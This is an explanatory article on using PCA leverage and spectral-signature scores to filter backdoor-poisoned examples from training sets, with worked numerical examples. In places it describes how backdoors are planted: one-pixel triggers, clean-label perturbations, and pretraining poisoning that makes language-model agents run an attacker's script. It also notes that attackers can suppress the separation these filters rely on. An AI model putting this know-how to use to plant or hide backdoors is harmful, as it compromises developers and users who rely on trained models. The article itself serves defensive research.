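# Can PCA leverage scores find poisoned training examples in a neural network's representations?

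## What is a poisoned training example, and why look for it inside the model?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds examples to a machine-learning model's training set, or alters examples already there, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. These added or altered examples are called poisoned examples. Developers scrape much of their training data from the web or collect it from crowdworkers and customers, and they can rarely check all of it by hand to find the poisoned examples among thousands or millions of clean ones. One approach is outlier detection, which uses statistics to find observations that don't fit the rest. PCA leverage is an outlier detection tool that measures how strongly one observation influences the main directions of variation in a dataset.

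Some poisoning lowers a model's accuracy across the board, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal such attacks. A backdoor is harder to notice because it is a behaviour that the model learns from poisoned examples but shows only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack, and one of its examples was a street-sign classifier that read stop signs as speed limits whenever a special sticker was on the sign.

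Most of what follows uses a smaller example from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images in each. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) put one grey pixel, which could pass for a bit of cloud, near the bottom right of each of a set of plane pictures. They labelled these pictures "bird" and added them to the training set. Networks trained on this data still classified 92–93% of ordinary test images correctly, about as many as a network trained on clean data. With 500 altered planes in the training set, the network also classified roughly nine in ten test planes as birds if they had the grey pixel. Adding 250 was not enough for this trigger, but it was enough for most of the others they tried.

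The threat extends beyond image classifiers. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in language models by poisoning 0.1% of their pretraining text, then trained the models to act as command-line agents using only clean data. On 92.7% of test prompts containing the trigger, the largest model issued a command to download and run the attacker's script in at least one of 32 attempts.

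### Wrong labels, right labels and no trigger at all

The altered planes have a false label, which is a weakness for the attacker. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each fitted its label. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images, and a person looking through them would see at once that something was wrong.

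An attacker can also leave the labels correct, but just adding the trigger to real birds mostly fails. When Turner and colleagues did this to 25% of a class, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one class. A network can recognise a bird by its own features, so it has little need to learn the trigger. They therefore made the birds harder to recognise before adding the trigger, either by using a generative network to blend them towards another class or by adding a small distortion computed to mislead a classifier. A person still sees a bird, but the trigger is now easier for the network to learn than the bird's own features. According to NIST, attacks with correct labels typically need more poisoned examples, but they assume a more realistic attacker, who can submit data without controlling how others label it.

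Poisoning can also work without a trigger. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) aimed to change how a network classified one chosen test image without altering the image itself. They took a picture from another class, altered it imperceptibly until the network's internal activations for it nearly matched those for the chosen image, and added it to the training set with its correct label. In a dog-versus-fish task where they retrained only the network's last layer, one poisoned picture was enough in all 1,099 trials. Such an attack may leave only a single odd example in the training set, whereas a backdoor normally leaves a group of examples with something in common. The filters considered here try to detect that kind of group.

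### What the defender has to work with

The defender has the suspect training set and can train a model on it, but does not know which examples are poisoned, what the trigger is, or which class it targets. Often the defender does not even know whether anyone has attacked the data. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure. The defender trains a network on the suspect data as usual, letting the backdoor form, then uses that network to compute some quantity for every training example and removes the examples with suspicious values. The defender can then train a new model on the remaining examples.

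Qi and colleagues also assume a small trusted set of 250 to 2,000 images for CIFAR-10. Other methods, including that of Tran and colleagues, don't need one. An outside auditor may have the finished model but no training data. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studies that case, where the task is to recover the trigger from the model because there are no examples to score.

A filter's catch rate is the share of poisoned examples it removes, and its clean loss is the share of clean examples it removes. (Qi and colleagues use the standard names, true positive rate and false positive rate.) Suppose a class contains 5,000 clean images and 500 poisoned ones, and a filter removes 750 images, of which 480 are poisoned. The catch rate is 480/500, or 96%, and the clean loss is 270/5,000, or 5.4%. Both rates are needed to judge a filter, because one that removed the whole class would have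 a perfect catch rate. A defender doesn't know which examples are poisoned and so can't calculate either rate, but researchers can because they planted the poison themselves.

Filtering can do harm even when there is no attack, because it can discard clean examples. The filter for image–caption data in *TraceGuard* (2026) removed 5% to 10% of the examples in clean single-source collections and 20% of those in a clean mixture of sources. Within the mixture, it removed about 41% of the examples from one source and about 6% from another.

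### Representations and principal components

An image enters a network as a list of pixel values. Each layer turns the list it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations, and the vector of activations at a chosen layer is the image's representation. Early layers tend to detect simple features such as edges, and later layers detect features more closely related to the classes. Tran and colleagues got their best results at the second-to-last of the network's repeated building blocks.

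Real representations can have hundreds of entries or more, but two are enough to show the mathematics. The table gives invented values for six images labelled "bird". The last image shows a plane with the trigger.

| Image | Representation | After centring | Squared score on first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird A | (3, 1) | (0, −2) | 2 |
| Bird B | (1, 3) | (−2, 0) | 2 |
| Bird C | (2, 2) | (−1, −1) | 2 |
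| Bird D | (3, 2) | (0, −1) | 0.5 |
| Bird E | (2, 3) | (−1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Plane with trigger | (7, 7) | (4, 4) | 32 |

Centring means subtracting the average representation, here (3, 3), so that the points average to zero. The covariance matrix then records how the activations vary, separately and together. In this example each activation has a variance of 22/6, about 3.7, and the covariance between them is 17/6, about 2.8. The covariance is positive because images with a high first activation tend to have a high second one, a pattern that comes almost entirely from the plane.

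The first principal component is the direction in which the centred points vary most, which here is the diagonal along which both activations rise together. The second component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first. With only two dimensions, that has to be the other diagonal. An example's score on a component is its coordinate along that component. The plane's score on the first component is (4 + 4)/√2, or about 5.7, which squares to 32. The squared scores of all six images add up to 39 on the first component and 5 on the second, so the plane accounts for 82% of the total on the first.

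Without the plane, the five birds vary most along the other diagonal, where their total is 5, compared with 0.6 along the plane's diagonal. Adding the plane therefore rotates the first component by 90 degrees, so that it points towards the plane. This is useful to a detector, but it happens only because the plane is so far out. If the plane's representation had been (3.5, 3.5), the total along its diagonal would have been about 3.4, and the first component would have stayed along the other diagonal.

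Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard way to calculate all this. It takes the centred representations as a matrix M, with one row per example and one column per activation, and factors it as M = USVᵀ. The columns of V are the principal components, and the product US contains the scores. S is a diagonal matrix of singular values, one per component, and the square of each is the sum of the squared scores on its component. In the example, the singular values are √39 and √5, roughly 6.2 and 2.2. Dividing their squares by the number of examples gives the variance along each component.

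### Why filters work class by class

Tran and colleagues sort the training examples by class before analysing them, as do Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. A classifier's later layers separate the classes, so across the whole training set the leading components should mostly describe the differences between birds, ships and horses, and a few hundred altered planes labelled "bird" should barely affect them. Within the images labelled "bird", the difference between the altered planes and the real birds should account for more of the variation.

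Splitting the data also raises the poisoned share, ε, which is the fraction of the analysed examples that are poisoned. The 500 planes are about 1% of the 50,500 training images but 9.1% of the 5,500 images labelled "bird". Experimenters can raise the share further by choosing which examples to analyse. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), which studies backdoors in networks that process streams of events, used a poisoning rate of 10%, but the pool given to the filters was about 16.5% poisoned because it held all 592 poisoned samples and only 3,000 clean ones. It is hard to interpret a catch rate without knowing the poisoned share in the data tested.

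A defender who filters by class has to run the filter on every class, because they do not know which one the attacker chose. If the filter removes a fixed fraction of each class, it discards clean images from the classes the attacker left untouched without removing any poisoned ones.

### Why the trigger may show up inside the network

Tran and colleagues tried to detect the grey pixel by applying their method directly to the images' pixels, but the signal was too weak. It was still too weak after they switched off the random flips and shifts that would otherwise have moved the pixel about during training. Photographs of birds vary so much in colour, pose and background that the difference made by one pixel is negligible in comparison.

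Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce errors on the labels. In the altered planes, nearly everything in the picture indicates "plane", but the label is "bird", and the grey pixel is the only feature that reliably predicts that label. Training therefore strengthens weights that detect the pixel and convert it into strong evidence for "bird". By the later layers, the one-pixel difference may have grown into a large shift in one direction that all the poisoned images share and the real birds lack. If this shift is large compared with the birds' own spread, it can dominate the first principal component. The spectral-signature score, which is an example's squared score on the first principal component of its class, relies on this amplification.

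Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a slightly different argument. They reason that a network gives a real member of a class and a poisoned one the same label for different reasons, and that this difference should be visible in the activations. They took stop signs that had a sticky note on them, labelled them as speed-limit signs, and trained a network. When they plotted the last hidden layer's activations on three principal components, the doctored stop signs and the real speed-limit signs formed two distinct clusters.

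The measurements by Tran and colleagues fit the argument. Adding the altered planes to the birds raised the largest singular value of the representations from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. In another example, with altered cars labelled "cat", the largest rose from 1,017 to 1,884. A few hundred more ordinary images could not have produced increases that large. Only projecting the representation vectors on the first component clearly separated clean images from poisoned ones. The two groups overlapped substantially when Tran and colleagues compared the vectors' lengths or projected them on a random direction.

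The more recent *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) supports the premise, reporting that networks generally learn poisoned examples more easily than honest ones. But it also reports that some honest examples end training with an equally low error, so no fixed cut-off on the error separates the two exactly.

None of this guarantees that poisoned examples will separate from clean ones. A trigger's effect can be large enough to change the predicted label but too small to stand out from the natural variation within a class. The pressure to amplify the trigger is probably weaker when the label is correct, because the rest of the image already supports that label. In one experiment by Shafahi and colleagues, training reduced the separation. Their poisoned image had no trigger, and its representation started out among those of the wrong class. When they retrained all the network's layers, the early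 layers changed so that the image ended up back among clean examples of its own class. Qi and colleagues add that separation in backdoored networks is harder to see when the poisoned share is low, that it varies between datasets, and that an attacker who knows defenders will look for it can suppress it.

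## What is PCA leverage, and how do statisticians use it to find outliers?

Leverage comes from regression, where it measures how strongly a single observation can pull a fitted line towards itself. Let X be a table of explanatory variables, with one row per observation, and let y be the list of outcomes to predict. The least-squares predictions are ŷ = Hy, where

H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

Statisticians call H the hat matrix because multiplying the outcomes y by H gives the predicted outcomes, ŷ. The i-th entry on its diagonal, h_i, is the leverage of observation i. If that observation's outcome rises by one unit while everything else stays the same, its predicted outcome rises by h_i units. In a regression of price on floor area for twenty flats and one mansion, the mansion's leverage would be close to 1, so the line would pass near the mansion's price, whatever that price was.

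Leverage in regression depends only on X, so a high value is a warning and doesn't prove that the observation has distorted the fit. *Randomized algorithms for matrices and data* (2011) describes a common rule of thumb of checking observations for errors when their leverage is more than two or three times the average.

### Applying leverage to principal components

PCA has no outcomes to predict. Mejia, Nebel and colleagues (2015), in *PCA leverage*, get round this by treating the scores on the leading components as the explanatory variables and the data themselves as the outcomes. In the notation introduced earlier, the centred data are M = USVᵀ and the scores are US. Suppose the analyst keeps only the first Q components, and therefore only the first Q columns of U and V and the first Q singular values. Putting X = US into the formula for the hat matrix gives

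H = US(SUᵀUS)⁻¹SUᵀ = UUᵀ

The columns of U have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so UᵀU is the identity matrix and the singular values cancel. The leverage of observation i is then

h_i = u_i1² + u_i2² + … + u_iQ²

An observation's score on component j is s_j × u_ij. The squared scores of all observations on that component add up to s_j², so u_ij² is the observation's share of that total. Its PCA leverage is the sum of its shares over the retained components.

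In the earlier example of five birds and a plane, the squared scores added up to 39 on the first component and 5 on the second. Dividing each image's squared scores by these totals and adding the two results gives its leverage.

| Image | Leverage with one component | Leverage with two components |
|---|---|---|
| Bird A | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Bird B | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Bird C | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Bird D | 0.01 | 0.11 |
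| Bird E | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Plane with trigger | 0.82 | 0.82 |

With one component, the plane stands out clearly. The second component adds nothing to the plane's leverage, but birds A and B each account for two-fifths of the total on it, so their leverage rises to 0.45 each. This component explains only 11% of the variance, but it counts as much toward leverage as the first because the singular values cancel in the leverage calculation.

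Mejia and colleagues designed PCA leverage for brain scans, which have far more variables than observations. If the analyst keeps every component of such data, all observations have the same leverage and the measure is useless. A class of 5,500 images with a few hundred activations each doesn't have that problem, but every minor component the analyst keeps still has the same weight as the first.

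### A fixed total

The shares on each component add up to 1, so total leverage is always Q, and the average over n observations is always Q/n. No observation can have a leverage above 1. (H is a projection, which means that H² = H. Comparing the diagonal entries of the two sides shows that h_i is at least as large as h_i², which is impossible for a number above 1.)

The leverages sum to the number of components, so one observation can gain leverage only if others lose it. With 200 observations and five components, the average leverage is 5/200, or 0.025. If one observation has a leverage of 0.9, the other 199 have a total leverage of 4.1 and an average of 0.0206.

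PCA leverage also ranks observations in the same order as score distance, which is how far an observation lies from the centre within the retained components, measured in standard deviations along each one. The variance of component j is s_j²/(n − 1). Dividing an observation's squared score by this variance gives (n − 1)u_ij², and summing over the retained components gives the squared score distance, (n − 1)h_i. This identity is exact if the analyst centred the data on the mean, and only approximate for other kinds of centring.

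*Robust PCA with FastHCS* (2014) gives the standard cut-off for score distance as the distance that 97.5% of normally distributed observations fall within, which is 2.24 for one component. The plane's score distance is √(5 × 0.82), or about 2.03, so the cut-off does not flag it. No point in a set of six can be more than 2.04 standard deviations from the mean, because an extreme point also inflates the standard deviation. The plane would be 17.5 standard deviations out along the same diagonal if the mean and standard deviation were calculated from the five birds alone. Robust methods try to recover a baseline like this without knowing which points are outliers. They are most needed when a group of outliers distorts the baseline, a failure called masking.

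### Finding spoiled images in brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records brain activity as a series of three-dimensional images, called volumes. A scan usually has hundreds of volumes, each with 100,000 to 200,000 measurement points, or voxels. Head movements and equipment faults spoil some of the volumes, and researchers want to remove these before they analyse the rest. The method of Mejia and colleagues has five steps:

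1. Arrange the scan as a table with one row per volume and one column per voxel. Subtract each column's median and divide by its median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from the median.
2. Decompose the table by SVD.
3. Keep the components whose variance is above average, but never fewer than 15 or more than 50.
4. Compute the leverage of each volume from the retained components.
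5. Flag every volume whose leverage is more than a chosen multiple of the median leverage.

The method keeps the principal components with above-average variance, according to both the paper and the documentation for Clever, a software package that implements the method. Some other accounts describe it as keeping enough components to explain half the variance.

The last step uses the median because the mean leverage is always Q/n, regardless of the leverage of a normal volume. Mejia and colleagues first recommended a cutoff of 3 times the median. When they tried multiples from 3 to 8, the choice made little difference, but 4 gave the most reliable results.

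In the bird example, the median leverage with one component is 0.05, and the plane's leverage is far above four times that. With two components, the median rises to 0.28. The plane's leverage is then less than three times the median, and no observation could reach four times the median because leverage cannot exceed 1. Having only six images exaggerates the problem, but Q also matters in large datasets. If clean data are normally distributed, the chi-squared distribution implies that a cutoff of four times the median would wrongly flag about 18% of them when Q is 1, 0.4% when Q is 5, and less than one in a million when Q is 15.

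A rule this cautious can also miss a large group of outliers. Shares on a component add up to 1, so even if the 500 altered planes among the 5,500 images labelled "bird" accounted for all of the first component, they would average only 1/500, or 0.002, on it. If the defender kept 15 components, the fewest that Mejia and colleagues allow, and the planes looked like ordinary birds on the other 14, the planes' total leverage would average about 0.0045. The median for the class would be about 0.0025, making the cut-off about 0.01, so the rule would miss nearly all the planes even though the first component separated them perfectly from the birds. With one component instead of 15, the same planes would have many times the median leverage. This is arithmetic, not an experimental result, but it means that a defender can't simply copy the settings that work for brain scans.

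The first step may also need to change. Many networks use activations that are exactly zero for most inputs. If an activation is nonzero only when the trigger is present, and 9% of the class is poisoned, its median and median absolute deviation are both zero. We can't divide the column by a median absolute deviation of zero, and dropping the column would discard the clearest evidence of the attack.

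Mejia and colleagues wanted a formal test to replace the rule of thumb, so they also proposed a robust distance, which takes its mean and covariance from the most tightly packed half or so of the data. In theory, if observations are independent and normally distributed, this distance has a known distribution for clean data, which gives a cut-off. In *A robust multivariate, non-parametric outlier identification method for scrubbing in fMRI*, Parlak, Zeshawn and colleagues (2023) tested such a cut-off on simulated clean data. It was meant to flag 1% of observations, but flagged 1.3% when they were independent and 6.1% when each was strongly correlated with the one before. Real scans also departed from the normal distribution in ways that outliers alone could not explain. Images in a training set don't follow one another in time, so correlation between observations is less of a worry for a defender,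 but there is no reason to expect a network's activations to be normally distributed.

### How well the method worked on brain scans

Mejia and colleagues tested their method on simulated scans in which they knew which volumes were bad. They started from clean stretches of three real scans, containing 89, 141 and 171 volumes, and kept one horizontal slice of each. From these they built three kinds of simulation. The first was a fixed image with random noise, the second added realistic brain activity, and the third also made the noise realistic. They then spoiled nine or ten volumes at a time by brightening the image, rotating it by up to five degrees, or adding stripes or a moving ghost image, and repeated this 1,000 times for each combination.

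When no volumes were spoiled, the method flagged almost nothing, so its clean loss was close to zero. When some volumes were spoiled, its catch rate tended to fall as the simulations became more realistic. Robust distance had a higher catch rate than leverage and a lower clean loss. Roughly 5% to 11% of volumes were spoiled, similar to the 9.1% in the altered-planes example. But the severity of the damage varied randomly between volumes, so a few badly spoiled ones could account for a large share of a component, whereas a backdoor trigger is likely to shift all the poisoned images by similar amounts.

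The second test used real scans from a collection covering 1,203 people at 16 sites. Nobody knew for certain which volumes were bad, so Mejia and colleagues measured whether removing the flagged ones made later results more consistent. They split each person's scan in half, mapped the same brain networks from each half, and counted the voxels that appeared in both maps. Removing high-leverage volumes increased the overlap by 87 voxels per network, with a 95% confidence interval of 71 to 103. Removing volumes by robust distance increased it by only 51, although leverage had done worse in the simulations. The gain from leverage was larger for scans that had failed a quality inspection (103 voxels) than for those that had passed (83), as expected if the method was removing real damage.

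Leverage can still flag a volume that looks normal. In one scan, it spiked at four points in time. The volumes at two of them had obvious stripes and a third had moderate ones, but the fourth had no visible fault. Robust distance flagged the three striped volumes but not the fourth. Measurements of head movement would probably have found only one of the four.

Mejia and colleagues assume that any volume with high leverage is bad. This is reasonable for fMRI because brain activity changes the signal very little compared with noise and faults, so a large deviation is unlikely to be brain activity. Elsewhere, high leverage can indicate useful data. *Fast approximation of matrix coherence and statistical leverage* (2011) notes that statisticians have long used leverage to find outliers, but also that some of the best algorithms for approximating large tables use it to choose which rows or columns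 to sample, because those with high leverage influence the result most. A photograph of a rare species may have high leverage within the class "bird" for the same reason.

### Why later versions select components by kurtosis

The components with the most variance aren't necessarily the best for finding outliers. A component can have a large variance because all the observations differ moderately along it, and including it raises every observation's leverage without helping to identify the outliers. *Projection scrubbing* (2021), a later method from the same research group, therefore looks for directions likely to represent faults before computing leverage.

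The method selects components with high kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. Parlak and colleagues, who use the same approach, standardise the scores on a component, average their fourth powers and subtract 3, so that a normal distribution has a kurtosis of zero. Faults in a scan tend to come in short bursts, so a component that captures one has scores near zero for most volumes and very large scores for a few. Raising those few to the fourth power produces a high kurtosis. By default, the method also replaces PCA with independent component analysis, which looks for components that are statistically independent of each other.

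In tests on real scans, *Projection scrubbing* improved the reliability of estimated connections between brain regions substantially more than removing volumes because of head movement did. So did DVARS, an existing measure based on changes in signal intensity. None of the methods noticeably improved predictions of a person's sex or cognitive ability from the scan.

fMRIscrub's *Projection scrubbing* documentation page describes the group's current software. By default, the software keeps a component only if its kurtosis is above the 99th percentile for normally distributed data of the same length, then flags observations whose leverage is more than four times the median. The page says that the method can be used on other high-dimensional data, but that users should switch off the default step that removes slow trends if their observations are not a time series. A defender working with images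 would therefore need to switch that step off.

Whether kurtosis would pick out a backdoor depends on the poisoned share, ε. Suppose a component separates the two groups perfectly, with all the clean examples at one point and all the poisoned ones at another. Its kurtosis is then

1/(ε(1 − ε)) − 6

The excess kurtosis is 95 when 1% of the class is poisoned and 6.1 when the share is 9.1%, as with the altered planes. Above about 21% it is negative, so the filter would discard the one component that reveals the attack. If the two groups are normally distributed with equal spread, the excess kurtosis is closer to zero but changes sign at the same share.

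Large classes create a different problem. With 5,500 normally distributed scores, the 99th percentile of kurtosis is only about 0.15. Components of real activations may often exceed that for reasons unrelated to poisoning, in which case the filter would keep most of them.

### What PCA leverage leaves out

PCA leverage ignores whatever lies off the retained components. The measure for that is orthogonal distance. To compute it, the analyst subtracts the centre of the data from an observation, then subtracts the part that the retained components can reproduce, and takes the length of what is left. In symbols, as *Robust PCA with FastHCS* gives it,

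OD_i = ‖x_i − t − (x_i − t)PPᵀ‖

where x_i is the observation written as a row, t is the centre and the columns of P are the retained components.

*Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) plots orthogonal distance against score distance in an outlier map. The components come from a robust fit such as ROBPCA, so that outliers don't influence them. Regular observations have small values for both distances. Points with a large score distance and a small orthogonal distance are "good leverage points", because they follow the pattern of the rest and can make the fitted components more accurate. Points with large values for both are "bad leverage points". Orthogonal outliers have a small score distance and a large orthogonal distance. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) notes that after projection onto the retained components, orthogonal outliers look exactly like regular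 observations. PCA leverage uses only the projected data, so it can't find them.

This happened in the bird example when the plane's representation was (3.5, 3.5) instead of (7, 7). The first component stayed along the diagonal on which the birds varied most, and the plane's score on that component was zero. If the defender keeps only that component, the plane has a leverage of 0, the lowest possible value, while birds A and B have 0.4 each. A filter that removed the images with the highest leverage would discard these two clean birds and keep the plane. The plane does have the largest orthogonal distance, at 1.53, while no bird's is above 0.6.

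*Interactive and Robust PCA Graphics with FSDA in MATLAB* (2026) combines the score distance and the orthogonal distance into one number, allowing for the correlation between them, and flags observations above a cut-off that becomes stricter as the number of observations grows. In its example of Italian places, Milan is extreme on both distances. Bolzano and Syracuse stand out mainly on orthogonal distance, so a filter based on leverage alone would probably have missed them. Rome, Naples and Frosinone have comparatively large score distances.

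Orthogonal distance is less useful when the analyst has discarded hundreds of components, because it adds up the ordinary variation along all of them. Suppose there are 600 discarded components and clean examples vary along each with a standard deviation of 1. Their squared orthogonal distances will average 600, with a standard deviation of about 35. If a poisoned example is five standard deviations out along one of those components, that adds only 25 to its squared distance, which is too little to distinguish it from a clean example.

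## How does PCA leverage relate to the spectral-signature score?

If the defender keeps only one component, PCA leverage and the spectral-signature score rank the examples of a class identically. With several components, the rankings can differ because leverage divides each squared score by the sum of squared scores on that component. This can help or hurt detection, depending on where the poisoned examples lie.

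### The 2018 algorithm

The method of Tran and colleagues needs a training set, a network with a chosen layer to supply the representations, and an upper limit on how many poisoned examples a class might contain. It has seven steps:

1. Train the network on the whole suspect training set.
2. Take one class and compute the representation of each of its n examples.
3. Subtract the class average from every representation and stack the results, x_1 to x_n, as the rows of a matrix M.
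4. Find v, the first right singular vector of M, which is the first principal component of the class.
5. Give each example the score τ_i = (v·x_i)².
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, taking one and a half times as many as the assumed limit.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every class, then train a new network on the remaining examples.

The new network starts from random weights because the first one already contains the backdoor. If the defender of a CIFAR-10 model sets the limit at 500, step 6 removes 750 images from each class. The extra 250 allow for clean images that score higher than some of the poisoned ones. (Tran and colleagues write this limit as ε and multiply it by 1.5. Here ε always means the poisoned share.)

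In practice, the defender has to guess the limit. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) argue that defenders are unlikely to know the real poisoning rate, so they remove a fixed percentage of the data.

Squaring the projection in step 5 gives the same score for the singular vectors v and −v, which are equally valid. It also makes the filter remove examples from both ends of the component. If the altered planes all lie far out on one side, a bird far out on the other side can still be among the 750 images removed.

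### One component gives the same ranking

The proof takes two lines. In the notation used earlier, M = USVᵀ, and v is the first column of V. The columns of V have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so multiplying both sides by v leaves only the first component:

Mv = s₁u₁

Row i of this equation is x_i·v = s₁u_i1. Squaring it gives

τ_i = s₁²u_i1²

With one component, the PCA leverage of example i is h_i = u_i1², so τ_i = s₁²h_i. The factor s₁² is the same for every example in the class, so τ_i and h_i rank the examples in the same order. In the example of five birds and a plane, s₁² was 39 and the plane's leverage was 0.82, which gives the squared score of 32 in the first table.

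Any test of the spectral-signature score is therefore also a test of one-component PCA leverage if the defender centres the data on the mean and removes a fixed number of examples. A cut-off at a multiple of the median would also flag the same examples under both scores, because multiplying every score by s₁² multiplies the median by s₁² too. The equivalence doesn't extend to the complete brain-scan method of Mejia and colleagues, which rescales every column before the decomposition and keeps at least 15 components.

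The factor s₁² matters when a defender compares classes. One-component leverages always average 1/n, whether or not the class contains poisoned examples. The average of τ is s₁²/n, which rises if poisoning increases s₁. Using the singular values that Tran and colleagues report, this average is about 285 for the birds alone and 473 with 500 altered planes included. For the cats, it rises from 207 to 645 when altered cars are included. The size of the raw score is therefore a hint about which class the attacker chose, and leverage discards this information. It is only a hint because the average also differs between clean birds and clean cats.

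### Several components can give different rankings

The simplest way to extend the spectral-signature score is to add up the squared projections on the first k components. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, proposed using the top k components because the first one alone did not work well enough on models of program code. For example i, the sum of squared projections is

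s₁²u_i1² + s₂²u_i2² + … + s_k²u_ik²

PCA leverage over the same components leaves out the factors s_j², which give components with large totals more weight in the sum.

Suppose a class has s₁² = 900 and s₂² = 100. Image A scores 6 on the first component and 0 on the second, and image B scores 0 and 5.

| Image | Scores | Sum of squared projections | PCA leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 0) | 36 | 36/900 = 0.04 |
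| B | (0, 5) | 25 | 25/100 = 0.25 |

A ranks first by the sum, and B ranks first by leverage. B accounts for 1/4 of the variation on its component, so at most four images can be as extreme as B on that component. A accounts for only 1/25 of the variation on its component, so up to 25 images could be as extreme as A.

Which ranking is more useful depends on which image is poisoned. If A is one of a group of altered planes that together created the first component, leverage ranks it below B, which is merely unusual. If the first component describes something harmless, such as background colour, and B is the altered plane, leverage ranks them correctly.

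The second situation arose earlier, when the plane's representation was (3.5, 3.5) and its score on the first component was zero. With both components included, the plane and two of the birds have the same sum of squared projections, 2.35, but the plane's leverage is 0.69 and those two birds' is 0.50 each. The plane's leverage is higher because it lies in a direction in which birds vary little, and leverage divides by that component's small total.

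How far the rankings diverge on real data depends on how quickly the singular values fall. Tran and colleagues report values of 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130 for the first three components when the altered planes are included. Relative to leverage, the sum weights each component by its squared singular value, so the first gets about twice the weight of the third. In the example with altered cars among the cats, the ratio is just over four. The ratio between the first and last components included never shrinks as the defender adds more, since each singular value is no larger than the one before.

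With the planes included, the second and third singular values are close to the first two for the birds alone, so the planes appear to have created a new first component and moved the birds' own components down one place. If so, the first component contains most of the evidence of the attack, and the next two mainly describe ordinary differences between birds. Giving all three equal weight would then make the planes harder to find.

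### Five scores compared

If a defender keeps every component, the sum of squared projections equals the squared Euclidean distance from the class average, which weights all directions equally. Leverage equals the squared classical Mahalanobis distance divided by n − 1. In this case, the Mahalanobis distance is the same as the score distance.

The table compares these scores with one based on robust whitening. In the last row, z_i is the representation of example i after this whitening, and w is the first principal component of the whitened data.

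| Score | Formula for example i | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component only (spectral signature) | s₁²u_i1² | Squared distance along the direction of greatest variation | Misses poisoned examples that differ in another direction |
| Sum of squared projections on k components | s₁²u_i1² + … + s_k²u_ik² | Squared distance within the first k components | Components with large variance dominate |
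| PCA leverage | u_i1² + … + u_iQ² | The example's share of the variation on each of Q components, added up | Minor components count fully, and a large group has to share its component |
| Full-rank leverage (classical Mahalanobis distance) | u_i1² + … + u_ir², where r is the number of components with any variance | The same, over every component | Hundreds of minor components can drown out the signal |
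| Robust whitening, then projection | (w·z_i)² | Squared distance along the most unusual direction, relative to the spread of clean data | Needs a good estimate of how clean data vary |

Analysts usually prefer to compute leverage from only the top few principal components, and *Efficient Anomaly Detection via Matrix Sketching* (Sharan, Gopalan and Wieder, 2018) explains why. If the data follow a normal distribution, full-rank leverage is the right measure, because it ranks observations by how improbable they are. But it is very sensitive to the smallest singular values, while most of the signal in real data tends to be in the largest ones.

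Full-rank leverage is especially unsuitable when representations have many entries. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) used representations with 4,096 entries in its CIFAR-10 experiments. If 5,500 such representations vary in all 4,096 directions, their average full-rank leverage is 4,096/5,500, or about 0.74. Leverage cannot exceed 1, so no image could have more than about 1.34 times the average.

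Sharan and colleagues point out that if the last retained singular value equals the first discarded one, the choice of components is arbitrary, and so are the resulting leverages. They therefore assume that the singular values drop clearly at the cut-off. In the bird and plane example, the squared singular value falls by 44% of s₁² after the first component but by only 7% of s₁² after the second, so keeping one component is a natural choice, while keeping exactly two is harder to justify.

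### Ordinary and robust whitening

Whitening rescales data so that they have a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlation between directions. Ordinary whitening uses the mean and covariance of all the examples, including any poisoned ones. After ordinary whitening of the Q retained components, example i has the coordinates

√(n − 1) × (u_i1, …, u_iQ)

The squared length of this vector is (n − 1)h_i, the squared score distance, so PCA leverage ranks examples by their distance from the centre after ordinary whitening.

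Once the data have the same variance in every direction, they have no first principal component. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to show why a defender needs a robust estimate. (In federated learning, many participants train one model without sharing their data.) The paper constructs a case where clean data vary very little in the direction of the poisoned examples and a lot in every other direction. Without whitening, the first component points away from the poisoned examples. With ordinary whitening, it is equally likely to point in any direction. In both cases the poisoned examples land near the centre of the projection, so the filter discards clean examples and the poisoned share of the remaining data rises.

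This argument applies to projection on a single direction. PCA leverage sums over all the retained directions, so it still includes the poisoned examples' contribution, mixed with ordinary variation from the other components.

Robust whitening uses estimates of the mean and covariance of the clean examples alone. Clean data then have a variance of about 1 in every direction, and a group of poisoned examples can add to the variance in its own direction. In the example with the plane at (3.5, 3.5), if the defender knew the mean and covariance of the five birds and whitened with these, the plane would be 4.7 standard deviations from the birds' average along its diagonal, while no bird would be more than 1.3 away along either diagonal. The first component of the whitened data would then point at the plane.

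Hayase and colleagues also tried their method with ordinary whitening to check whether the robust estimate was necessary. Their last step gives extra weight to directions in which the whitened data still vary more than expected. Ordinary whitening leaves no such directions, so every direction should receive equal weight, which reduces the score to PCA leverage over k components. This is an inference from their formulas, and they do not state it themselves. It may not hold in practice, because the formula for the weights can become zero divided by zero in this case, and the result then depends on how the software handles rounding.

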